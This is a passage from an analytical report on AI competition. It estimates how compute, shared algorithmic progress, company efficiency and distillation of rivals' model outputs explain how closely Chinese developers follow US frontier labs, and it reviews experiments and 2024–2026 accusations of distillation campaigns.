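| DeepSeek | 0.28 | 0.22 | 2 times |

The 61-fold gap that Mertens and colleagues emphasise is between Microsoft and small developers. The widest gap between two named companies, Nvidia and DeepSeek, is about 27-fold. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have similar estimates, but the regression can't show that any of the three was more efficient than a small developer, because it includes few of their models and the compute figures are uncertain.

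### A follower with a tenth of the compute

Suppose a leader trained a model in spring 2023 that scored 50%, and a follower trained one in late 2024 with a tenth as much compute. Having less compute lowers the follower's score by 0.79 in log-odds. Shared progress over about 19 months, the time from the middle of the first period to the middle of the last, raises it by 0.69. The follower's model therefore ends up 0.10 below the leader's, with a score of about 48%.

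That is far longer than the seven months by which Chinese models trailed on the Epoch index, because the example compares the follower's budget with an old one. A follower that spends a tenth of what the leader spends now may be spending nearly as much as the leader did a year or two ago. Between GPT-3 and GPT-4, training compute at OpenAI rose 67-fold in 34 months, or about 4.4-fold a year. If that rate continued, the leader's log-odds would rise each year by

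0.43 (shared progress) + 0.79 × log₁₀(4.4) ≈ 0.93

A follower with a constant tenfold handicap would trail by 0.79 ÷ 0.93 ≈ 0.85 years, or about ten months. The inputs are too rough for the difference between ten months and seven to mean much. Compute and shared methods can therefore produce lags of roughly the observed length without special skill on the follower's part. This doesn't rule out copying, since the period term includes anything that made all developers more efficient, which could include training on a rival's answers.

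The calculation also assumes steady progress. The estimated period terms are 0.70 for the second period and 0.69 for the third, so all the measured gain occurred by the middle of 2024. With standard errors of 0.18 and 0.13, the estimates are too imprecise to show whether progress stopped.

### How far to trust the estimates

The results vary greatly with the sample. Mertens and colleagues ran the same regression on the 122 models from major developers, then on the smaller and larger halves of that group. The last column applies their conversion formula.

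| Sample | Models | Effect of ten times more compute | Shared progress by the last period | Shared progress as compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All developers | 809 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 7.5 times |
| Major developers | 122 | 0.89 | 0.31 | 2.2 times |
| Major developers, smaller models | 61 | 1.10 | 0.26 | 1.7 times |
| Major developers, larger models | 61 | 0.47 | 0.80 | 51 times |

Among the larger models, shared progress more than makes up for a tenfold gap in compute, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that scale dominates at the frontier. One likely reason for the conflict is that outsiders often have to guess how much compute the largest models took. Random errors in those guesses make the regression underestimate the effect of compute. Dividing shared progress by that effect then overstates how much compute it is equivalent to.

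Sixteen of the models have compute figures from LifeArchitect.AI, a website that publishes estimates for models whose developers disclose nothing. Its estimate for GPT-4.5 is about 4 × 10^27 operations. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind its Claude models, and that most of those released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations. If the figure for GPT-4.5 is also too high, its compute term is too large and its leftover too small. An overestimate of about 44-fold would produce its leftover of −1.3, although GPT-4.5 may instead have been an inefficient model.

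Mertens and colleagues reran the analysis without the 16 models and concluded that scale was still the main driver. The best model in that version is DeepSeek-V3, whose compute they put at 10^25.8 operations. The formula gives this figure if all 671 billion of V3's weights process every token, but V3 uses only 37 billion for each token. Counting only those gives about 3.3 × 10^24, an eighteenth as much. At the same value of β, the correction would cut compute's contribution from 1.5 to about 0.5, out of the 1.8 rise in log-odds that the two scores imply. It would also raise DeepSeek's estimated efficiency, and the overestimate probably explains in part why a company known for saving compute comes last in the table.

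The company terms have the opposite problem, because they include gains from using other models. Mertens and colleagues list "teacher models" among the things a company term may reflect. Microsoft's small Phi models were trained largely on text written by other models, and Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a larger model and training it on that model's outputs. The equation counts the compute used to train the student model but not the teacher. A developer that distilled a rival's model would look skilful, so a high company term could reflect either secret methods or copying.

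The remaining limits narrow what the results apply to:

- The main analysis uses one multiple-choice test. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, shared progress was worth 11 times the compute instead of 7.5, and the gap between efficient and inefficient models grew from 41-fold to 186-fold.
- The compute figures cover the final training run, mostly its pretraining, and leave out experiments. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning models, including o1, because they had no data on the compute these use when answering. Adding them back made frontier progress depend less on scale.
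- Many of the 809 models are retrained versions of the same base models. Token counts for 211 base models cover 770 of the entries from the main leaderboard, so the sample is less varied than its size suggests.

The estimated effect of compute is the most reliable, because it is clearly positive in every sample. The estimates of how much shared progress and company skill add are much less certain.

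### Innovating, replicating or distilling

In April 2026, Epoch AI described how a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute might catch up by inventing better methods, replicating the leaders' methods, or training on the outputs of their models. Each approach narrows the gap only if it helps that developer more than it helps the leaders. If both become twice as efficient, the leaders still have ten times as much effective compute.

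**Innovating.** Scarcity gives a small developer reason to try risky designs, but testing ideas also takes compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

On this formula, a developer with as much research labour as the leader but a tenth of the research compute progresses at 10^(−0.45), or about 35%, of the leader's pace. It would need 6.6 times the labour to keep up. The exponents are assumptions that Tadepalli used to study Anthropic, but they show why talent alone is unlikely to explain the similar capabilities. The richer companies also compete for the same people. Epoch AI puts junior researchers' pay at OpenAI and Anthropic at about $350,000 a year, roughly double DeepSeek's $100,000 to $200,000 after adjusting for local prices.

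Epoch AI's main examples of replication are the academic copy of AlphaFold 2 and the reasoning models that followed o1. It has also heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced a reasoning model within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. Epoch AI still thinks replication is unlikely to offset a tenfold gap, because leaders can copy followers too, and followers still have to find out what works and train a new model. Economic research on knowledge spillovers also suggests modest effects. By one estimate, a firm's market value rises 2% to 3% when others working on similar technology increase their research spending by 10%, though market value is only loosely related to compute efficiency.

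Epoch AI considers distilling the most promising of the three, and guesses from patchy evidence that it can save several times the compute. On the estimates of Mertens and colleagues, a threefold saving would add 0.38 in log-odds, offsetting about half the effect of a tenfold compute gap.

Epoch AI concludes that compute-poor developers probably can't close the whole gap. Lags can still be short, since a developer that never matches the leader can follow ten months behind. The argument is weakest on replication, because its two-week example concerns one of the richest companies and so doesn't show how fast a method reaches a poorer rival.

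### How fast methods improve

The worked example depends on how quickly shared progress cuts the compute needed for a given level of capability. If methods improve faster, a follower with a fixed budget reaches an old frontier sooner. Published estimates of the yearly reduction range from about twofold to sixtyfold.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects several of the lower estimates of algorithmic progress. The best known, based on 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023, is that the pretraining compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) instead reports training experiments with older and newer methods. At the upper end of the estimates, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) considers only models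 that reached a given capability with less compute than any before them.

| Source of the estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain in compute efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Pretraining, extrapolated to 10^23 operations | 2.2 times |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | Image recognition | 2.5 times (1.4–8) |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | Pretraining of language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7 times (1.8–6.3) |
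| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | Prices for running open-weight models, adjusted for better hardware | 3.2 times (1.5–6.8) |
| Mertens and colleagues | MMLU-Pro scores, converted to a yearly rate | about 3.5 times |
| Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* | Best guess, including post-training | 10 times (2–50) |
| MIRI | Catching up with an earlier level, 2023–2025 | 16–60 times |

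The highest figures measure how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. A reply on the forum LessWrong to *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* attributes the result mainly to Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers used a great deal of compute to make up for less efficient methods. The next company to reach the same level needed far less, partly because the first had used compute wastefully. This catch-up rate is the relevant one for a follower, but it isn't a measure of shared progress because it combines better methods with distillation and the leaders' mistakes.

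Most earlier estimates assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any one time. Epoch AI reports an objection by the researcher Parker Whitfill that, because of this assumption, the true rate could be as much as nine times slower or faster than one of Epoch's own estimates. The company terms in Mertens and colleagues' equation address this problem directly.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from LSTMs, an older network design, to transformers. The gain from this switch grew with the size of the training run, from 6.3-fold at 10^15 operations to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. The largest experiments were about 100,000 times smaller than the runs to which the researchers extrapolated, so the size of the gain at the frontier is uncertain.

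Methods that work best at large scale help a rich developer more than a poor one, even when both know them. Mertens and colleagues tested for this by letting the effect of compute differ between periods. The estimated effect was 0.13 and then 0.16 higher than in the first period, which would favour rich developers, but the standard errors were larger than these increases.

### Whether secret methods spread

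Developers behave as if their methods would help rivals. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, describing it as information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

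Some of this secrecy has since eased. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pachocki wanted a shared measure for safety limits, although the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". Kaplan (2026) released Anthropic's loss curve 12 days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Such curves show how fast a company is progressing without revealing its methods. For example, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that OpenAI's loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than before.

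A method is hard to keep secret because it can be very small. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) identify 44 ways an outsider could obtain one, and note that a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough. The main defence they propose is to divide knowledge so that few employees know a whole method. Defending against the most capable governments could require isolated buildings and limits on travel and communication, which would also slow the research.

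Openness sped up rivals in at least one comparison. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) compared phases in which participants could see the best solution so far with phases in which they could not. Participants set about 2.3 times as many new records in the open phases over the same interval. They were not AI companies with billions of dollars at stake, so the size of the effect may not be the same for such companies.

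In November 2026 the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress on the Epoch index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. The blogger suggests that both companies gained from the same advance, large-scale reinforcement learning, about a year apart. If so, the rumour that Anthropic reproduced a reasoning model in two weeks is a poor guide to when it could use the method at full scale. Anthropic released its first reasoning model five months after o1, but its progress sped up about a year after OpenAI's. However, two changes of slope in noisy data are weak evidence, and other explanations for Anthropic's speed-up, such as help from its own coding agents, fit the same dates.

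Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) prove in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that when one developer's compute keeps growing faster than another's, the performance gap between them must eventually vanish on any measure with an upper limit, such as a percentage score. On a measure with no upper limit, the gap vanishes only if performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

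In Mertens and colleagues' equation, log-odds rise steadily with log compute and have no upper limit, so a widening gap in log compute means a widening gap in log-odds. The two developers' percentage scores still converge as both approach 100%.

The proof assumes that better methods and hardware reach everyone. Fogelson and colleagues acknowledge that a leader might keep some advances to itself, which would slow the followers. Developers' results on limited measures would still converge as long as shared progress did not stop altogether, but this might take a long time, and the gap could widen first.

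The regression can't show whether company advantages fade, because it gives each company one term for the whole 30 months. A method that leaked after a year would look the same as one that stayed secret. Estimates of how the terms changed over time would have been the most direct evidence that secret methods spread, but Mertens and colleagues had too few models per company to make them.

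## Copying through model outputs: experiments and documents

Experiments can measure the benefit of training on a rival's answers more directly than a regression, which can't separate that benefit from a developer's own skill. Researchers train one copy of a model on a teacher model's answers and another copy without them, then compare the two. Many of the documents about real developers are good evidence that copying occurred, but few indicate how much it contributed, and most date from 2026, after the period this report covers.

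### Answers and weights

Distillation originally had a narrower meaning. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, traces the technique to a method that Google researchers developed in 2015 for image and speech recognition. Helen Toner leads a technology policy centre at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023.

In the 2015 method, the student learns to match the teacher's probability for every possible output. For a language model, the loss at each token would be

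loss = −Σ p(w) × ln q(w)

where p(w) is the teacher's probability for word w, q(w) is the student's, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. Suppose the teacher gives "so" 70%, "thus" 20% and "but" 10%. The student learns all three numbers at once. A rival's public service normally returns only text, so the student sees a single word, perhaps "so", and its loss is −ln q("so"). Averaged over many samples, the two losses are equal, but text reveals the teacher's preferences one choice at a time.

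The 2015 distillation method needs information that rivals' services don't expose. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open model Olmo 3, therefore prefers the term "synthetic data" for what companies do with rivals' outputs.

Stealing a model's weights gives a developer more than distillation does. Toner estimates that the weights of a leading model fill a file of several terabytes. A thief who obtained it would have all the model's abilities without the staff, the months of research or the tens to hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training, and could modify the model at will. In distillation, a student model starts from its own base model and learns only what another model's answers contain. This can speed up or replace some stages of development, mostly by supplying training data, but it can't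 deliver the whole model.

Toner's examples of known thefts include an attacker reading internal messages about OpenAI's methods in 2023 and an employee taking files on Google's chips in 2022 and 2023. None of her examples involves the weights of a frontier model.

### The students of R1

The most detailed public experiment is DeepSeek's. After training R1, the company used it to produce 800,000 samples and fine-tuned six smaller open-weight models on them, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family. The smaller models received no reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimates that this required about 4 billion tokens of text, about 0.03% of the amount used to pretrain R1's base model.

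The table gives the results from *DeepSeek-R1* as percentages of problems solved, except for the Codeforces column, which gives a competitive programming rating. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 | 2029 |
| Qwen student, 32 billion weights | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 | 1691 |
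| Qwen student, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 | 1481 |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 | 1189 |
| Qwen student, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 | 954 |
| Llama student, 70 billion | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 | 1633 |
| Llama student, 8 billion | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 | 1205 |
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 | 759 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.0 | 78.3 | 65.0 | 38.9 | 717 |

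The smallest student solved three times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o, a far larger model. It scored well below GPT-4o on GPQA, a multiple-choice test where guessing scores 25%, and solved about half as many problems on LiveCodeBench. Its advantage on the AIME came from training on long worked solutions, which GPT-4o had not been trained to write.

Smaller students generally scored lower, with a much larger drop on the AIME than on MATH. From the largest Qwen student to the smallest, the MATH score fell by 10 points and the AIME score by 44. Size wasn't the only factor, since the Llama student with 70 billion weights did slightly worse on the AIME than the Qwen student with 32 billion.

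These scores combine what the students learned from R1 with what they already knew. A second experiment separates the two better. DeepSeek trained the 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5 base model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science, without showing it R1's answers.

| 32-billion-weight Qwen model | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
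|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, Alibaba's own reasoning model | 50.0 | 90.6 | 54.5 | 41.9 |
| Trained on R1's answers | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

DeepSeek's reinforcement learning brought the model level with Alibaba's, but training it on R1's answers instead produced scores 26 points higher on the AIME and 17 points higher on LiveCodeBench. DeepSeek concluded that reinforcement learning on a small model takes enormous computing power and may still not equal distillation. The gap looks similar at a smaller size. The older Qwen2-Math-7B scored 22.3% on the AIME with reinforcement learning alone, compared with 55.5% for a model of that size trained on R1's answers.

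For a follower, this is the most important result in the experiments, because it shows that training on a good teacher's outputs can improve a base model more than a developer's own reasoning training. But the comparison leaves out the cost of the teacher. It is also close to the best case, since DeepSeek owned R1 and had all of its reasoning text. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from September 2024, and Lambert thinks fear of distillation is also the likely reason Google stopped showing Gemini's.

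### Smaller teams and other teachers

Small groups got large gains from far fewer examples. At the end of January 2025, researchers at Stanford and other institutions released s1, a version of the 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model fine-tuned on 1,000 questions with reasoning written by one of Google's Gemini models. Its AIME score rose from 27% to 57%, above o1-preview's 45%. Part of the increase came from a technique that forces the model to keep reasoning when it would otherwise stop. On GPQA, s1 scored 60%, below o1-preview's 73%.

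The Qwen model that s1 started from already contained the mathematics, because Alibaba had paid to train it. The 1,000 examples mostly taught the model to use that knowledge at greater length, so the s1 result does not show that a frontier model can be built for a few dollars. The 13-point deficit on graduate science questions suggests that the examples helped less in subjects where the model had less knowledge.

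Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, used distillation as one part of its training. According to Epoch AI, it outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth as many training tokens. Other changes contributed too, so distillation reduced the number of tokens needed by at most a factor of six in this case.

Generating the teacher models' text also took a lot of compute. Olmo 3's fine-tuning set held about 20 billion tokens, and Lambert reports that the team used millions of GPU-hours on a government supercomputer and donated cloud computing to produce its synthetic data. For comparison, DeepSeek-V3's pretraining took 2.7 million GPU-hours, although on different chips. A team without such a grant can buy the text from a company with a stronger model, which is why Lambert calls distillation a shortcut to more compute.

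OpenAI's "mini" models are a third source of evidence. Judging from their speed, Epoch AI thinks they plausibly have several times fewer weights than the models they learned from. They do only slightly worse on many tests, and human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. However, OpenAI has full access to its own models, so it can use methods that a rival cannot.

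### Beyond the tested benchmarks

Epoch AI tried to estimate how much compute was saved by distilling models from R1, and the results varied widely by test. A distilled model needed several times less pretraining compute than an ordinary model with the same score on GPQA, and hundreds or thousands of times less on MATH. A general improvement would have produced more consistent figures, so Epoch AI's guess of a several-fold saving across a broad range of skills is very rough.

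Several findings point to why the gains shrink outside the tests:

- Facts take up space in a model's weights, and a small student has less of it. OpenAI's mini models do worse on questions that depend on recalling knowledge.
- A developer chooses which questions to put to the teacher and tends to choose ones like those on well-known benchmarks. The student may then score better than it performs in ordinary use.
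- A stronger teacher is not always a better one. Lambert, posting as natolambert, in *How distillation is used today*, reports that the leading fully open projects had great difficulty updating their recipes to use the strongest models, and that a smaller, unexpected model often taught best. Some teachers' outputs made the student worse.

The benefit also depends on what the student model can already do. Natolambert expects it to be greatest when a developer enters a new field, such as the research physics problems in the CritPt benchmark, where American models are far ahead. A first set of worked answers gives the student a starting point that it would otherwise have to find by trial and error. The advantage has faded in ordinary mathematics because many models, including open ones, now write good solutions.

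The experiments tested students only on short problems with checkable answers, which suit both distillation and reinforcement learning. They included no long, open-ended work, so the R1 students' results don't show whether a student of this kind would match its teacher on a software task lasting several hours.

### The stage that a rival's answers can't replace

In reinforcement learning, a model must generate its own attempts, which takes most of the computing. A rival's answer can't replace an attempt, because it is often something the model would almost never have written, so rewarding it teaches the model little. Lambert considers this the largest gap in the public debate about distillation. Training the best models now takes large-scale reinforcement learning, for which a developer needs its own chips, software and practice tasks.

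R1's students seem to contradict this, because they reasoned well without reinforcement learning. But they inherited the results of R1's reinforcement learning, and none of them matched R1 on any test in the table. A company that only distilled a rival's reasoning would stay behind the rival's model, but it could pass that model if it then trained the student with reinforcement learning. Lambert points out that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was for a time better than Anthropic's larger Opus, which he believes had taught it.

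The blogger Beren reaches a similar view in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026). Beren thinks that relatively few examples of a frontier model's text give a student model a good first grasp of how to reason, especially if the developer adds them before pretraining ends, but that distillation is far from the main cause of Chinese progress.

However, a rival's model can also write practice questions for reinforcement learning or grade the student's attempts, and Anthropic accuses DeepSeek of using Claude as a grader. Natolambert doubts that this matters much, because learned graders give unreliable rewards and the strongest models are too expensive to use at that scale. As reinforcement learning takes up more of post-training, the first set of examples contributes less to final performance, so distillation probably contributed more in 2024 and early 2025 than it does in 2026.

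### Documents from 2024 and 2025

The clearest records from the period of the arrivals are research papers whose authors described what they had done. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review, published in November 2026, of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. Three of the papers it describes are dated:

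- In November 2024, two months after OpenAI released o1-preview, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1. They had GPT-4o mini translate them, and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages. They also warned that relying on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs.
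- In April 2025, Alibaba's own researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models.
- In February 2026, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan described training a small model on GPT-4o's plans for coordinating several AI agents.

Of the three, the Alibaba paper is the strongest evidence that a leading developer learned from an American rival before the end of 2025. It covers smaller models and additional languages rather than the flagship that trailed OpenAI's o3 by three months. The first paper shows how quickly an outside team could use o1's answers, but that team was at a university, not a competing developer.

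The best-known accusation of the period came in January 2025, when the press reported that researchers at OpenAI thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek answered in September, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the company told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the base model had been trained on whatever AI-written text was on the web.

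According to the paper, DeepSeek trained the base model only on web pages and e-books and did not intentionally add synthetic data, but it found a "significant number" of answers by OpenAI's models on some of the pages. DeepSeek acknowledges that the base model may have gained knowledge from other models this way. This amounts to unintentional distillation, and every developer that collected web text after ChatGPT's release faced the same exposure.

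Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face who reviewed the paper, could not be completely sure that R1 was not trained on OpenAI examples, but he thought other laboratories' replications showed that DeepSeek's recipe was probably good enough without them. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, thought the rebuttal was as convincing as any publication could make it.

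Their argument is strong on whether R1 needed OpenAI's reasoning text, since a model can learn to reason from rewards alone, but weaker on whether R1 received any, because DeepSeek has not published its training data. The denial also covers only reasoning examples. R1's later training included non-reasoning data from V3's fine-tuning set, and the answer to the referees does not establish who or what wrote that data.

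### The accusations of 2026

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent a memo to the House select committee on competition with China. The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat* reports that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of continuing to "free-ride" on the capabilities of American laboratories. OpenAI described evidence of "ongoing attempts", so the memo concerns activity in or shortly before 2026, a year after R1's release.

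Eleven days later, Anthropic published much more detailed figures in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It said three companies had conducted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 accounts that it called fraudulent.

| Company | Exchanges | Skills targeted, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Programming as an agent, use of software tools |
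| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Agents, tool use, programming, data analysis, vision |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, politically sensitive questions |

Anthropic attributed the activity with high confidence, partly because account data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and pointed to specific DeepSeek researchers. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, it saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to that version within 24 hours. This is good evidence that copying occurred and that MiniMax valued it, though nobody outside Anthropic has checked the records. Anthropic did not date the campaigns, so they can't be matched to particular models from 2025.

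The exchange counts are less informative about the effect. If an exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, as Lambert assumes, Moonshot and MiniMax together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, or 7 to 20 times Olmo 3's fine-tuning set. Lambert thinks that amount could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. Epoch AI estimates about 100 billion tokens for MiniMax alone.

DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are less than a fifth of the number of samples R1 produced for its student models, and Lambert expects them to have had a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model. But s1 improved greatly with 1,000 examples, so the small number of exchanges does not prove that their effect was small. That depends on whether they taught the model something it had not yet learned, and a company that had already trained R1 had less to gain than the s1 team did.

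On 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, sent federal departments a memo on "adversarial distillation". PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026) reports that he accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of industrial-scale distillation campaigns. He did not name any company, according to Defense One (2026), and he conceded that models built this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original", as quoted by Asia Times. A response from Fudan University in Shanghai interpreted the memo as an escalation of technology controls and a sign of American unease about China's open models.

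Anthropic made its largest accusation in June. According to SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October report by an American policy group, Anthropic alleged more than 28.8 million exchanges by operators linked to Alibaba between 22 April and 5 June 2026. Those exchanges came too late to explain any model from 2023 to 2025. SCSP labels all of Anthropic's figures as allegations by the provider that nobody has independently verified.

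In July, US Commerce Department officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu, who defended it as a standard technique and made no concrete commitments, according to the Reuters review. Distillation is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service restrict the use of their outputs to train competing models, so the American companies' complaint is primarily about breach of contract.

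Sorted by date, the documents look like this:

| Date | Document | Period it concerns | Evidence that copying occurred | Evidence of its contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | University paper on o1's answers | Late 2024 | Strong, by the researchers' own account | Limited to one experiment |
| April 2025 | Alibaba paper on GPT-4 and GPT-4o | Up to early 2025 | Strong, by the company's own account | None for flagship models |
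| September 2025 | DeepSeek's answer to the referees | R1, January 2025 | Denies copied reasoning, admits AI text from the web | Replications suggest R1 did not need it |
| February 2026 | OpenAI's memo | Around early 2026 | An accusation | None |
| February 2026 | Anthropic's figures | Undated | Detailed, but unverified | Volume only |
| April 2026 | White House memo | Around early 2026 | An accusation, no company named | Says copies fall short of the original |
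| June 2026 | Anthropic's figures on Alibaba | April to June 2026 | Detailed, but unverified | Volume only |
| November 2026 | Reuters review | 2024 to 2026 | Strong for the papers it describes | Conflicting opinions |

### How much it contributed

Anthropic claims that the rapid advances of the accused laboratories depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models, but did not say how it measured this. Just Security, an online journal on law and security, goes almost as far, concluding that China's apparent efficiency gains did not come from engineering alone. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason for the narrower gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, describing it as one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

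Only one public estimate gives distillation's effect in months. In July 2026 Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, put the American lead over China at six to nine months and said it could have been 12 to 18 without distillation (Seth 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Those ranges imply that distillation shortened the lead by three to 12 months. Chhabra gave no method, and Anthropic was campaigning for tighter export controls at the time.

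The regression by Mertens and colleagues allows a rough check, with the same 0.79 gain in log-odds for tenfold compute and the same yearly gain of 0.93 at the frontier. If distillation makes a follower's compute go s times further, it shortens the lag by

months saved = 12 × 0.79 × log₁₀(s) ÷ 0.93

A twofold saving is worth three months, a threefold saving five months, and a sixfold saving, the upper limit implied by Olmo 3, eight months. The low end of Chhabra's range is therefore compatible with Epoch AI's guess of a several-fold saving. The high end would require a 15-fold saving, and Epoch AI doubts that distillation reaches even tenfold. These inputs are all uncertain, and the calculation assumes that a post-training gain is equivalent to extra training compute, so it can rule out extreme claims but can't give a precise figure.

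Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research institute, told a House committee in April 2026 that the campaigns were serious but did not fully explain Chinese progress. Chan (2026) argued that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent, and that American researchers recognise the innovations in Chinese papers. His examples include attention designs from DeepSeek and Moonshot that need less computing and memory. Distillation could not have supplied these designs, because a rival model's answers don't reveal its architecture.

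Toner told the Senate six days later that there was strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models, but that public information did not show how much this helped them. She thought distillation was unlikely to be the only or even the main reason they follow so closely, and considered several other factors at least as important. Neither witness offered a measurement, but their view is more persuasive than the claim that distillation was the main cause, because it fits the experimental results and does not depend on unpublished evidence.

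The timing of benchmark gains is also some evidence against distillation as the main force. By SCSP's approximate reading of the Epoch index, the American lead over China fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to three in January 2025, when R1 came out, then widened to about nine by November 2025. If distillation had been the main force and had grown as the accusations suggest, the gap should have kept closing. But American models may have improved faster in 2025, and SCSP warns that benchmark data can't separate the effects of Chinese engineering from those of copying.

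Beren expects that closing off leading companies' outputs would not greatly hamper the Chinese laboratories. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback that would hit independent start-ups hardest, because large companies such as Xiaomi and ByteDance have plenty of their own data. The delays reported in late 2026 are an early test of these predictions, but new limits on rented chips arrived at the same time and could also explain them.

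### Distillation by Western developers

Western developers also use distillation constantly, mostly on their own models. Google distils its large Gemini models into the cheaper Flash versions, and academics in many countries train on the outputs of commercial models. Toner says this is largely accepted as long as the result doesn't compete with the original. According to Lambert, American academics and open-model builders worried in 2022 and 2023 about breaking the terms of service, but the worry faded in 2024, and no provider had acted against a smaller developer. Microsoft (2026) published a letter in August urging policymakers not to confuse legitimate distillation with misappropriation.

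Developers now also train on the outputs of Chinese models. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, reports that the American start-up Thinking Machines pretrained its model Inkling independently but began fine-tuning it on text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The article adds that the company could legally do this with an open Chinese model but not with GPT or Claude. If Moonshot had trained on Claude's answers, as Anthropic alleges, some of Claude's habits may have reached an American rival through Kimi.

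## Comparing the models: shared errors and shared representations

Habits that pass from one model to another through training text should leave traces in the finished models. Researchers can look for these traces without the developers' help by asking many models the same questions or by comparing the numbers that open-weight models compute internally.

However, a shared error can have several causes. Suppose two companies' models give the same wrong date for a battle. Both may have been trained on the same web page containing the error. Both developers may have used a tuning method that rewards confident guesses. One model may have been trained on the other's answers. Or the surviving evidence may be misleading, so that any careful reader would arrive at the same wrong date.

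### Correcting for chance

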